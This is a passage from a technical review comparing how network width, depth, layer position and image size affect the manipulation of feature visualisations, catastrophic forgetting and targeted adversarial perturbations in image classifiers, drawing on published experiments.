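Parameter count seems to make no difference here, but the comparison covers only a narrow range of relevant sizes. AlexNet has 61 million parameters, while EfficientNet, judging by its accuracy, was probably the smallest version, with about 5 million. However, most of AlexNet's parameters come after the manipulated layer, where they cannot affect that layer's channels. Up to that layer, AlexNet has about 2.5 million weights and EfficientNet has at most 4 million.

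Layer position mattered much more than architecture. When Nanfack and colleagues manipulated AlexNet's five convolutional layers one at a time, the content scores from the first layer to the fifth were 0.043, 0.056, 0.127, 0.205 and 0.249. The later layers changed more, but final accuracy stayed between 56.1% and 56.3%. Fine-tuning without manipulation gave a score of only 0.001 for the fifth layer.

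Nanfack and colleagues offer two explanations. A later layer has more weights before it, which gives fine-tuning more freedom. In AlexNet, about 23,000 weights affect the first layer's channels, compared with 2.5 million for the fifth layer's. Early layers also detect edges and colours that the rest of the network needs, so changing them can destroy information that later layers cannot recover.

The first explanation resembles the argument that extra capacity makes steering easier, but the experiment does not distinguish it from the second explanation. The experiment also compares layers within one network, so it varies a channel's position rather than the network's total depth.

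Changing the top photographs did not steer the synthetic visualisations. Nanfack and colleagues also tried to make goldfish photographs the top photographs for every channel in AlexNet's fifth layer. In one channel, goldfish made up most of the new top photographs, but the synthetic image still suggested a preference for cats. An architecture's susceptibility therefore has to be measured separately for each kind of explanation. This result does not show that synthetic images are harder to manipulate, because the fine-tuning did not target them.

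## Experiments on width, depth and what retraining erases

Narrow networks lose far more accuracy than wide ones when they are steered. In the sixteen-network experiment, the shallowest ×8 network lost 51 percentage points and the shallowest ×64 network lost 5. The loss may be catastrophic forgetting, the sharp drop in performance on an earlier task that often occurs when a network trains on a new one. Here the earlier task is classifying photographs, and the new task is producing gradients that lead to the target image.

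Researchers in continual learning, the study of networks that learn tasks one after another, have measured how forgetting varies with width and depth. Their experiments apply to steering only by analogy, because they did not involve feature visualisation.

### Forgetting on sequences of tasks

In *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2022), Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues trained networks on two sequences of tasks. For the first, they trained fully connected networks with two hidden layers on five tasks, each using handwritten digits rotated by a different angle from 0 to 90 degrees. For the second, they trained 10-layer wide residual networks on 20 tasks, each with five classes from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories.

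Mirzadeh and colleagues trained each network for five passes through a task's data and then never trained it on that data again. They tuned the training settings separately for each network size and averaged the results over at least five runs. For each task except the last, they subtracted the network's final accuracy from its best accuracy on that task. The mean of these differences is the average forgetting. With only two tasks, it is the fall in accuracy on the first, which is how the steering experiments measure damage.

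| Tasks | Width | Average forgetting (points) | Accuracy just after learning a task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 32 | 36.9 | 95.5 |
| | 128 | 31.5 | 96.0 |
| | 512 | 29.6 | 96.4 |
| | 2,048 | 26.7 | 96.6 |
| CIFAR-100 classes | ×1 | 37.3 | 81.1 |
| | ×2 | 34.9 | 82.9 |
| | ×4 | 33.8 | 83.9 |
| | ×8 | 29.4 | 87.5 |

Wider networks forgot less, even though they also reached higher accuracy on new tasks. The narrow networks had enough capacity for all the tasks. The network of width 32 reached 91.2% accuracy when trained on all five rotations together, but averaged only 65.9% after learning them in sequence.

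Adding layers, by contrast, increased forgetting. On the digits, going from two to eight hidden layers at a width of 128 raised it from 31.5 to 35.4 points. On CIFAR-100, forgetting was 29.4 points in a 10-layer network with 3.7 million parameters and 36.2 points in a narrower 28-layer network with 3.6 million.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also widened individual layers of a network with three hidden layers, each 64 units wide. Widening the first to 1,024 units reduced forgetting from 37.2 to 29.8 points, while widening the second or third barely changed it. This may be relevant to Bareeva and colleagues' hypothesis that first-layer filters help to store the target image. However, the first layer connects to every pixel, so widening it also added many more weights than widening the others.

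### Why width might help and depth might hurt

The first proposed mechanism is lazy training, in which the weights barely move. Suppose an output is the sum of m weights and must rise by 1. Each weight has to rise by only 1/m, so the weights together move a distance of 1/√m. This distance is 0.1 for 100 weights and 0.01 for 10,000.

A short move limits the damage to the earlier task:

L₁(w₂) − L₁(w₁) ≤ D × G

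Here w₁ and w₂ are the weights after the first and second tasks, and L₁ is the loss on the first task. D is the distance between w₁ and w₂, and G is the steepest slope of L₁ within distance D of w₁. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that wider networks stayed closer to their first solution, relative to the size of their weights, but deeper networks did not.

The direction of the move matters too. A small training step on the second task changes the loss on the first by approximately

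−η ∇L₁ · ∇L₂

where η is the step size and the gradients are taken with respect to the weights. If the gradients point in opposing directions, their product is negative and the first loss rises. If they are perpendicular, the product is zero and the step does almost no harm. The measured angles between the gradients of different tasks were closer to 90 degrees in wider networks. More of the values in those gradients were also close to zero, so each step changed fewer weights substantially.

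The third mechanism is that depth can enlarge the gradient reaching the first layer, because the gradient passes backwards through every later layer and each layer's weights can increase it. If every layer enlarged it by a factor of 1.2, six extra layers would make it about three times as large (1.2⁶ ≈ 3.0). While training on the fifth rotation, Mirzadeh and colleagues measured a first-layer gradient almost three times as large in an eight-layer network as in a two-layer one. Larger gradients can push the weights further from the earlier solution. The supporting formula shows how depth could cause forgetting but doesn't prove that it must, because it gives only an upper limit on the gradient and ignores normalisation layers.

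### The follow-up on more architectures

In *Architecture Matters in Continual Learning* (2022), Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues extended the comparison to plain convolutional networks, standard residual networks and vision transformers. They doubled the training on each CIFAR-100 task to ten passes. Widening a three-layer convolutional network from ×1 to ×16 reduced average forgetting from 12.6 to 4.7 points. On ImageNet, split into ten tasks of 100 classes, widening a convolutional network from ×3 to ×12 reduced forgetting from 5.4 to 2.8 points.

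The effect of depth was less consistent, as these CIFAR-100 results show.

| Network | Layers | Average forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain convolutional, ×4 | 3 → 6 | 8.7 → 12.4 |
| Plain convolutional, ×8 | 3 → 6 | 8.0 → 10.7 |
| Vision transformer | 2 → 4 | 15.9 → 21.9 |
| Wide residual, ×10 | 10 → 16 → 28 | 31.7 → 37.6 → 35.8 |
| Standard residual | 18 → 34 | 36.8 → 39.9 |
| Standard residual, wider design | 50 → 101 | 9.5 → 9.2 |

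The plain convolutional networks are the most similar to the VGG-style networks in the steering experiment, and in both cases doubling their depth increased forgetting. Results for the standard residual networks are harder to interpret. Mirzadeh and colleagues attribute the large drop in forgetting between the 34-layer and 50-layer versions to width, but on the ImageNet tasks the 50-layer version forgot slightly more (19.0 points against 17.3).

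Architecture could matter more than width or depth. Forgetting was 12.6 points in a plain convolutional network and 36.5 points in a wide residual network, each with about 0.3 million parameters.

### Why another experiment found no effect of width

In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu had earlier found that width made almost no difference to forgetting. They split CIFAR-10 into two tasks of five classes and trained VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks on one task and then the other. Wider networks performed better on both tasks, but their accuracy on the first task fell by almost the same percentage as that of narrower networks. This disagreement matters for the steering analogy because the sixteen steered networks were also VGG-style networks trained on CIFAR-10.

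Part of the explanation may be that Ramasesh and colleagues tested a smaller range of widths. Their networks varied roughly tenfold in parameter count, but only about threefold in width. In the first study by Mirzadeh and colleagues, even a fourfold increase in width, from ×1 to ×4, reduced forgetting on CIFAR-100 by only 3.5 points, with standard deviations above 2 points, so an effect of that size would be easy to miss.

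Training length probably matters more. Ramasesh and colleagues trained their networks on each task with 30 passes through 25,000 pictures, enough for the networks to classify every training picture correctly. Mirzadeh and colleagues used five passes through 2,500 pictures in their first CIFAR-100 experiment, so their networks processed one-sixtieth as many pictures per task.

In *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023) trained 10-layer wide residual networks for different lengths of time on tasks from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Wider networks forgot less after a few passes per task, but this advantage disappeared when training continued until the networks had fully learned each task. The weights kept moving substantially even in very wide networks, so training was not lazy.

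Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, then separated the effect of width from that of laziness, which is how little a network's internal features change during training. They split CIFAR-10 into five tasks and trained residual networks with two ways of scaling the outputs and learning rate as width grew. Under the usual scaling, wider networks changed their features less and forgot less. When the other scaling kept feature change constant across widths, extra width no longer reduced forgetting. Longer training also increased feature change and forgetting, which fits the findings of Wenger and colleagues.

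These results largely reconcile the earlier studies. Width reduces forgetting when it makes training lazier, but long training can remove that advantage. The benefit of width for steering may therefore depend on how long fine-tuning lasts and how large its steps are. Testing a single schedule cannot show whether the benefit would appear under others.

### Diminishing returns and the evidence on depth

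*On the Diminishing Returns of Width for Continual Learning* (Guha and Lakshman, 2024) extended the rotated-digit experiment to a width of 65,536 units. Forgetting fell from 37.7 points at width 32 to 32.6 at 1,024 and 26.6 at 32,768, but no further at 65,536. Each doubling up to 32,768 reduced forgetting by about one point, so each added unit helped less. On pictures of clothing, increasing the width across the entire range reduced forgetting by less than two points.

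They also derived an upper limit on how much a network's outputs for old data can change. The limit is proportional to W^(−β), where W is the width and β depends on the data. They estimated β as 0.31 for the digits and 0.12 for the clothing, so doubling the width lowers the limit by 19% and 8% respectively. The proof assumes that weights move less in wider networks, and their measurements support this assumption.

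The same limit grows exponentially with depth, but Guha and Lakshman's experiments on depth gave mixed results. Forgetting rose between one and three layers on two of four datasets, and the change on the other two was too small to interpret. Beyond four hidden layers, forgetting fell on three of the four. They attribute this fall to poor training, because the deepest networks had less to forget after learning less in the first place.

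Other studies cast doubt on large first-layer gradients as the explanation for the effect of depth. Ramasesh and colleagues trained networks on two tasks in sequence, then restored some layers to their values from before the second task. Restoring the last layers recovered much more accuracy on the first task than restoring the first layers. *Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning* (2025) reports that forgetting is faster and greater in later layers, and that extra channels slow it.

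Graldi and colleagues suggest instead that depth increases forgetting by increasing feature change. When they scaled down each layer's contribution to keep feature change constant, forgetting stayed about the same as they added layers. They call this evidence preliminary. *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2026) offers another explanation, based on a theoretical result that depth tends to slow a network's convergence as it learns a sequence of tasks.

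Depth does not always hurt. In *Grow-Prune-Freeze Networks* (2026), a study of navigation by smell, deeper networks outperformed wider, shallower ones in nearly every experiment. The paper suggests that the small amount of training data may explain the difference.

### Does forgetting explain the damage from steering?

Greater width helps in both kinds of experiment, but it helps much more in steering. In the shallowest steered networks, three doublings of width cut the accuracy loss from 51 points to 5. In the first CIFAR-100 experiment by Mirzadeh and colleagues, three doublings reduced forgetting by only about a fifth.

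The narrowest steered networks may therefore have a problem beyond forgetting. In the continual-learning experiments, even narrow networks could handle all the tasks when trained on them together. Steering also trains on both aims together, because the preservation loss applies throughout fine-tuning. The narrowest networks still lost 51 points, which suggests that the two aims conflict in a small network, perhaps because it has little spare capacity. The trade-off weight may also have favoured manipulation too strongly in the narrow networks.

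Depth is a bigger problem for the analogy. Bareeva and colleagues' sixteen networks come in four depths at each width, and moving from one depth to the next greater one reduced the accuracy loss in ten of twelve cases, while most of the forgetting studies found the opposite.

The preservation loss might explain this reversal. In ordinary continual learning, nothing corrects a deep network when training on a new task moves its weights away from the old solution. In steering, the preservation loss penalises the resulting changes in the network's responses. A deep network's greater flexibility could then become an advantage, because the network has more ways to satisfy both aims. None of these experiments tests this hypothesis.

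The nearest evidence comes from replay, in which a network trains on stored examples from old tasks alongside the new data. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that replaying 100 stored examples reduced forgetting on CIFAR-100 from 37.3 to 24.7 points at width ×1 and from 29.4 to 18.8 at width ×8. Wider networks therefore still forgot less when they continued to see old data, as the steering results would suggest. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not test replay at different depths. ResNet-50's loss of accuracy at low values of α shows that preservation matters, but it gives no evidence about depth either.

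Parameter count alone does not explain the reversal, because the deeper networks had more weights than the shallower ones both in the steering experiments and in the continual-learning experiments, where they forgot more. The new task could matter, since shaping gradients in a tunnel of unnatural images may disturb a classifier differently from learning new classes.

A direct test would steer networks of one width and several depths while varying the number of ordinary images in the preservation loss, from the full training set down to none. It would compare drops in accuracy at the same distance from the target, over several fine-tuning runs per network. Without preservation, every network might eventually fall to the 10% accuracy expected from guessing, so the test would have to record accuracy throughout fine-tuning.

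If the hypothesis is right, deeper networks should lose less accuracy than shallower ones with the full training set, but more when the preservation images are removed. If they still lose less without those images, something else must explain the difference.

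## Experiments that change the image and leave the network fixed

A targeted perturbation changes only the image, so its size measures how much the image must change before the network assigns it a chosen wrong class. A network that requires a larger change is more robust.

### The optimisation problem

Let x be an image that the network classifies correctly, δ a change to that image, and t the target class. The problem is to find the δ that

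minimises L(f(x + δ), t) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here f gives the class scores, L is a loss that falls as the network's probability for class t rises, and ε is the largest allowed size of the change δ. Researchers usually measure that size by either the largest change to any single pixel value or the straight-line distance between the two images. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines the untargeted version as raising the loss for the correct class and accepting any wrong answer.

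A classifier with four pixel values and three classes is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose its scores are

cat = 2x₁ + x₃, dog = x₁ + x₂ + x₄, truck = 2x₄

and the image is (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5). Cat wins with 1.7, against 1.5 for dog and 1.0 for truck.

The dog score minus the cat score is −x₁ + x₂ − x₃ + x₄, which equals −0.2 for this image. Lowering x₁ and x₃ by ε and raising x₂ and x₄ by ε adds 4ε to the difference, so the dog score is higher than the cat score when ε exceeds 0.05.

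The truck score must exceed both the cat and dog scores. The truck score minus the cat score is −2x₁ − x₃ + 2x₄, which starts at −0.7 and can rise by 5ε, so it can become positive once ε exceeds 0.14. The truck score minus the dog score is −x₁ − x₂ + x₄, which starts at −0.5 and can rise by only 3ε, so ε must exceed about 0.167 for it to become positive.

| Image | Largest change | Cat | Dog | Truck |
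|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.40, 0.50, 0.50) | none | **1.70** | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| (0.54, 0.46, 0.44, 0.56) | 0.06 | 1.52 | **1.56** | 1.12 |
| (0.43, 0.23, 0.33, 0.67) | 0.17 | 1.19 | 1.33 | **1.34** |

Here, steering the image to truck takes a change more than three times as large as reaching the nearest wrong class. The size of the change needed also depends on the number of pixels. With 400 pixel values, weights of the same size and the same gap of 0.2 between dog and cat, a change of 0.0005 per value would be enough. This example exaggerates the effect of adding pixels, because networks with more inputs usually have smaller weights.

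### Matching a second image inside the network

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, replaced the target class with a target picture. They took a source image and a guide image, then altered the source so that its activations at a chosen layer came close to those of the guide:

minimise ‖φₖ(I) − φₖ(guide)‖² subject to ‖I − source‖∞ < ε

Here φₖ(I) is the list of activations that image I produces at layer k, and the second condition keeps every pixel value within ε of its value in the source. In most experiments ε was 10 on a scale from 0 to 255. The altered image still looked like the source, and Sabour and colleagues found no altered natural image in which the guide was visible.

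Most of their tests used CaffeNet, an eight-layer network much like AlexNet. They divided the distance between the altered image's activations and the guide's by the original distance between the source's activations and the guide's. A ratio of 0 would be a perfect match.

| Layer | ε = 5 | ε = 10 | ε = 15 | ε = 20 | ε = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second convolutional layer | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
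| Seventh layer (fully connected) | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

A change too small to notice removed 88% of the distance to the guide image's activations at the seventh layer, but only 34% at the second. In 100 random pairs matched at the seventh layer, CaffeNet gave the altered image the guide's class 95 times and never the source's. The altered images also produced ordinary-looking activations. In 71% of cases, the three images with the most similar activations were the same for the altered image as for the guide.

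Part of the difference between layers may come from how many activations the search has to match. The search can adjust 154,587 values in the input image to match 4,096 activations at the seventh layer or 186,624 at the second convolutional layer. This count doesn't explain the whole difference, because a normalisation layer just after the second convolution has only 43,264 activations, and its ratio at ε = 10 was also 0.66. Each layer may also amplify a small change, which would allow activations in later layers to change more.

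The linear example does not explain the result either. When Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with its best linear approximation around the source image, the search never brought the activations closer than 80% of the original distance. Training doesn't seem necessary, since the ratio at the seventh layer was again 0.12 at ε = 10 with random orthonormal weights, and 0.26 with ordinary random weights. The structure of the network may therefore be enough to make such matches possible.

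These figures compare layers within one network, so they don't show whether a deeper network would be easier to fool. Failures on LeNet, a small convolutional network, hint that it might be. The method worked there for some MNIST and CIFAR-10 pictures, but others needed changes so large that traces of the guide became visible. Sabour and colleagues suggested network depth, the size of the image patch each unit covers and the kind of image as possible reasons, but did not test them. CaffeNet's images also have about 50 times as many values as CIFAR-10's, so the search has far more to adjust.

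Representation matching and steering both aim at a particular picture, but steering a feature visualisation requires fine-tuning that in some sense stores the target in the weights. Matching a guide requires only the activations that the unchanged network already produces for it, so extra storage capacity gives no obvious advantage.

### Depth in ordinarily trained networks

elShehaby and Matrawy (2025), in *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks*, trained fully connected networks with one to five hidden layers on two tasks. One was recognising MNIST digits from 784 pixel values, and the other was detecting malicious network traffic from 78 features. They used an untargeted method that computes the gradient once and moves every input value by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss.

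| Hidden layers | Digits, ε = 0 | Digits, ε = 0.04 | Digits, ε = 0.1 | Malicious traffic detected, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.3% | 76.4% | 35.3% | 70.0% |
| 2 | 88.9% | 76.5% | 42.5% | 53.3% |
| 3 | 87.4% | 74.9% | 47.9% | 28.5% |
| 4 | 90.7% | 75.0% | 50.1% | 32.5% |
| 5 | 89.5% | 73.4% | 45.1% | 0.0% |

They conclude that depth has no significant effect on robustness for images but can reduce it for network traffic. The traffic result is clearer. Without perturbation, every network detected at least 99.9% of malicious traffic, but at ε = 0.1 the deepest network missed all of it.

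The digit results vary more with depth than the conclusion implies. At ε = 0.1, the deeper networks were 7 to 15 points more accurate than the one with a single hidden layer, but at ε = 0.04 the three deepest were slightly less accurate. elShehaby and Matrawy do not report a significance test. Their networks' accuracy on unperturbed images, 87% to 91%, is also low for MNIST, where the small convolutional network that Bareeva and colleagues steered scored 99.67%. Undertrained networks may respond to perturbations differently from well-trained ones.

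The design does not isolate depth, because the networks with four and five hidden layers have a layer of 512 units, while no layer in the shallower networks has more than 128. A single gradient step can also miss perturbations that a longer search would find, and it may miss more of them in some networks than in others.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), by the same pair, addressed the last problem by testing about 2,200 configurations on network traffic with the single-step method and two iterative ones. Under all three methods, perturbation overturned a larger share of correct predictions as depth increased, so the earlier traffic result was not just a product of the weaker search. However, the study used the same five layouts as before, so width still varied along with depth.

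The experiments also varied the number of input features from 12 to 123. Perturbations succeeded less often with 30 features than with 12 in several configurations, but much more often as the number rose further. More features may help by letting the search spread small changes more widely.

This evidence applies only loosely to images. Traffic features include categories and quantities with fixed relationships, so an altered list of numbers may not describe any traffic that could exist. Pixels have no such restrictions, so the digit experiment is more relevant to image classifiers, even though its result is less clear.

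### Width in ordinarily trained networks

The most direct evidence on width comes from *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026), which measured the average distance from an image to the decision boundary, that is, to the nearest point where the network's answer changes. Distance is a better basis for comparing networks than the steepness of their scores, because multiplying every score by ten makes them steeper without changing any answer.

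Von Berg and colleagues trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers, each 128 to 2,048 units wide, to classify MNIST or CIFAR-10 images. They also trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with widths from 128 to 1,024. All the networks they compared reached at least 99% accuracy on their training images. To estimate the distance for each image, they tried larger and larger perturbations until the network's classification changed.

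The average distance rose with width and then levelled off. The trend also appeared in networks whose units could only switch between fixed values, so it doesn't depend on smooth scores. Von Berg and colleagues connect it with a version of the law of robustness for classifiers, under which a network needs many parameters to fit the training data and keep it far from the boundary. They expect the levelling off because a classifier that pushes its boundary too far from some images must misclassify others.

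These results call for caution because exact distances are impractical to compute, and a search that misses a nearby boundary makes a network look more robust than it is. The fully connected CIFAR-10 networks also classified only about half of the test images correctly, which is poor by the standards of the steering experiments. Still, von Berg and colleagues found the same upward trend in convolutional networks, which are closer to the VGG-style networks that Bareeva and colleagues steered.

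These distances are untargeted. A particular target class may be only slightly further from an image than the nearest boundary is, or much further, as the truck was in the small example. This experiment doesn't show whether width affects the two distances differently.

### Networks trained on perturbed images

Adversarial training directly trains a network to resist perturbations, which ordinary training does not. At each step, it perturbs the training images to make the network misclassify them, then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the perturbed images correctly.

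Madry and colleagues (2018) argued that training a network to resist perturbed images takes more capacity than ordinary training, because the decision boundary must stay some distance from every image as well as separate the classes. In their experiments, very small digit classifiers learned nothing useful when trained on strongly perturbed images, while larger ones succeeded. More capacity also helped on CIFAR-10.

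Wu and colleagues (2021) then questioned whether greater width always helps. A network handles a perturbed image correctly if it classifies the original correctly and doesn't change its answer. They found that, with the same training settings, wider networks were more accurate on the original images but less stable under perturbation, so overall robustness could fall. Wider networks benefited from their size when training gave more weight to stability. Using one setting for every width can therefore understate how robust wide networks can be, just as using a single trade-off weight α can distort a steering comparison.

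Huang and colleagues (2021) varied the width and depth of different stages of a wide residual network and found that robustness depends on where the extra capacity is added. *NERO-Net* (2026), which searches for robust architectures automatically, reports that in their study, reducing width and depth in the last stage could improve robustness. Adding parameters therefore does not necessarily make a network more robust. *NERO-Net* also points out that such studies often rely on adversarial training, which makes it hard to tell how much of the robustness comes from the architecture.

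*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) reviews two later studies of larger networks. Singh and colleagues (2023) found that larger ImageNet models were generally more accurate on perturbed images. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with large amounts of synthetic data. They found that robustness improved with both model and dataset size but levelled off near 90% accuracy. Some of the remaining errors were on perturbed images that people also misclassified.

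A network can resist perturbations of its training images but not of new ones, and earlier theoretical bounds on this risk grew with width and depth. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) derives a bound on the extra complexity that perturbations introduce, and this bound need not grow with width or depth. In the paper's classification experiment, the measured gap between training and new images also did not increase sharply as the networks became wider or deeper. These results remove one reason to expect large networks to be fragile, but they don't show that large networks are robust.

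### Scale in recent image models

Zimmerli and colleagues' own experiment covered 36 image models with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters. They altered ImageNet photographs by shifting colours, overlaying geometric masks, adding objects and applying blur or other corruption, and also tested artistic renderings. For each model, they measured how often such changes turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Across the models, the average rate followed

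failure rate (%) = 141.18 − 13.39 log₁₀(number of parameters)

A tenfold increase in parameters was therefore associated with a drop of about 13 percentage points. The formula gives about 42% for ResNet-50, which has 25.6 million parameters, and about 20% for a model with 1.14 billion.

Larger models usually also had more training data. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, a tenfold increase in parameters still went with a fall of 12.5 points, compared with 0.5 points for a tenfold increase in data. But the models also differed in architecture, training method and data quality. The largest DINOv2 model, which has 1.14 billion parameters and was trained on carefully selected images, failed 10.3% of the time, about half the rate that the formula gives for its size.

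None of these changes was a targeted perturbation. Zimmerli and colleagues did not use the models' gradients, limit the size of the changes or choose which wrong answer the models should give. A model that recognises a fox behind a mask might still fail when a search can adjust every pixel. The researchers name gradient-based tests as future work.

The evidence up to 2026 therefore suggests that scale helps, but not uniformly. Wider networks keep their decision boundaries further from images, up to a point. Extra capacity can improve adversarial training if the training settings suit the network. The effect of depth depends on the data and the strength of the perturbation. None of these 2025 and 2026 experiments varies width and depth separately in adversarially trained image classifiers, so the older findings about where to place capacity remain the most specific.

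### Why larger images are easier to perturb

The size of the image has a more consistent effect than the size of the network. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of image size by shrinking the same images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. They used three collections: vegetable seeds, dishes of food, and AI-generated pictures that the network had to trace to one of ten image generators. For each collection and size, they trained four architectures in four ways, including adversarial training, for a total of 192 networks.

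For every test image, they searched for the smallest change that changed the predicted class, then recorded the mean squared error that was enough to do this for 90% of the images. The table gives the square root of that error on the 0-to-255 scale for the most robust network at each size. The last two columns show how many times larger the mean squared error had to be when they chose the target class.

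| Collection | Typical change per value, 64 → 400 pixels | Extra cost, average target | Extra cost, hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6 → 1.7 | 3.8 → 2.3 | 6.3 → 3.2 |
| Food | 4.5 → 1.9 | 3.6 → 2.6 | 5.5 → 4.4 |
| AI-generated pictures | 2.2 → under 0.5 | 3.5 → 3.9 | 6.5 → 6.5 |

Larger images needed smaller changes per value in all three collections. The food results are the easiest to compare across sizes, because adversarially trained ResNet-50 was the most robust network at all four. In those results, the extra change needed to reach an average target, expressed as a ratio, fell steadily from 3.6 to 3.2, 2.9 and 2.6. For the AI-generated pictures, the most robust network changed as the images grew, and the ratio fell and then rose. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that such ratios become unreliable when the perturbations are tiny.

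These figures are ratios of squared errors, so they overstate how much more the picture changes. A ratio of 2.6 means a typical change about 1.6 times as large. Some of the increase may also come from the search, because Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tuned the step size for untargeted perturbations but kept it fixed for targeted ones.

"Easier" here means a smaller change per value. A picture 400 pixels wide has 39 times as many values as one 64 pixels wide, but the mean squared error for food fell only about 5.6-fold, so the straight-line distance between the original and altered pictures grew by a factor of about 2.6. This distance also grew in the other two collections. By the measure von Berg and colleagues used, the larger images were further from the boundary, but the change was harder to see because it was spread over many more pixels.

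A geometric argument offers one explanation. In a space with many dimensions, nearly all points lie close to the boundary of any large region, provided the points are well spread out. If each class of images fills its part of the space evenly enough, almost every image must have a misclassified neighbour. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended this argument to targeted perturbations. If every class occupies at least a fraction V of the space, their proof multiplies the required mean squared error by roughly

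(1 + √(ln(1/V) / (πnγ)))²

where n is the number of values in the image and γ is the untargeted mean squared error. With V = 0.05 and γ = 0.0001, this factor is about 3.5 for an image 64 pixels wide and 1.3 for one 400 pixels wide. As n grows it approaches 1, so choosing the target eventually costs almost nothing extra.

Real images do not meet the condition, however. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume of the smallest box, aligned with the main directions of variation, that held all the images of a class. That volume shrank roughly as e^(−λn), and λ grew with image size, from an average of 0.80 for seed pictures 32 pixels wide to 2.91 at 96 pixels. The untargeted guarantee is informative only if πγ exceeds λ. With γ at 0.0001 or less, πγ is at most about 0.0003, which is thousands of times too small. The theory therefore does not explain the experimental results, although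 they go in the direction it predicts.

One of the four architectures used a frozen CLIP encoder, which always received pictures resized to 224 pixels a side, followed by a small trained classifier. Without any defence, the mean squared error needed on the food pictures still fell by a factor of 6.5 between the smallest and largest picture sizes. Since the encoder's input size never changed, a larger network input cannot be the whole explanation. The finer detail in larger pictures may also matter. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the main cause is geometry, the distribution of real images or the architecture of neural networks.

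### Why a network can be easy to rewrite but hard to fool

Widening a network gives fine-tuning more weights to adjust, but the number of pixels a perturbation can change stays the same. Von Berg and colleagues' results suggest that the extra weights can even make perturbation harder, because ordinary training uses them to increase the margin around each image. Those weights stay fixed during the search for a perturbation, whereas fine-tuning can change them.

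A larger image makes perturbation easier by providing more values to adjust, but it makes fine-tuning harder because the target to reproduce is more detailed. For example, ResNet-50's steered visualisation reproduced only parts of the Dalmatian photograph. Yet on food pictures 400 pixels wide, an untargeted change of less than one step on the 0-to-255 scale was typically enough to make an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 give a wrong answer.
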